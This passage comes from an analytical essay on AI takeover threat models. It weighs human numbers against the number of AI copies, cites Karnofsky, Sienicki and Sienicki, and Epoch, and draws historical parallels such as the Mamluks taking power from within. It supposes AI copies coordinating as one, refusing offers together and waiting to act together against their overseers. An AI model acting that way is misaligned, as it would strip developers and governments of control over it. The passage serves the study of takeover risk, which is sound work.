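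Most of the world's 8 billion people would also play no part in a struggle over computer networks. Suppose one person in 2,000 had the skills to help defend them. That would be 4 million people, and fewer than a million would be at work at any moment. By Karnofsky's estimate of the computing power each copy needs, Colossus 2 alone could run almost three times that many copies. The defenders would have AI copies too, so they wouldn't necessarily lose.

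People's main advantage at present is that they own the chips, run the power stations and command the armies. They could lose much of this without any change in the number of people or copies, for example if governments put AI systems in charge of more weapons. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gradual version in which institutions hand over more and more decisions until people have no realistic way to take them back. Having more people would help little in that case, because there would be no battle in which they could use their numbers.

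A large population scattered across the world does make extinction harder to cause. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why people in very different places and circumstances would all fail to survive or adapt. A disaster could destroy every major government without coming close to killing everyone.

### Where the comparison with countries fails

The number of AI copies could double in a few months, which no country's population can do. Epoch estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, faster than raw computing power, because newer chips also have better memory and connections. At that rate, a side with a tenth of its rival's copies would reach its rival's present number in about 18 months. Governments have usually had years to respond to a rising power, yet the Qing still responded too late. But for now, this growth happens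 because people choose to pay for it.

Copies of one model also share a single origin. A developer that still controlled the servers could retrain or stop all of them, a power no emperor had over his subjects. If the developer lost control, their shared origin could make the copies more united than any army, since they would not be divided by region, family or religion. The Mongols recruited enemy commanders one at a time by offering them rank, but an offer that won over one copy might win over all of them. If one copy refused, the others would probably refuse the same offer too.

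Countries at war usually begin with separate territories and armies, but AI copies already work inside the companies and governments they would have to defeat. Karnofsky compares an AI takeover to a civil war or revolution, in which would-be rebels avoid hopeless attacks and wait until they can act together. Egypt's Mamluks, who were only a small part of the population, are an even closer parallel. Their masters had bought, trained and armed them as soldiers, and they took over the state from within.
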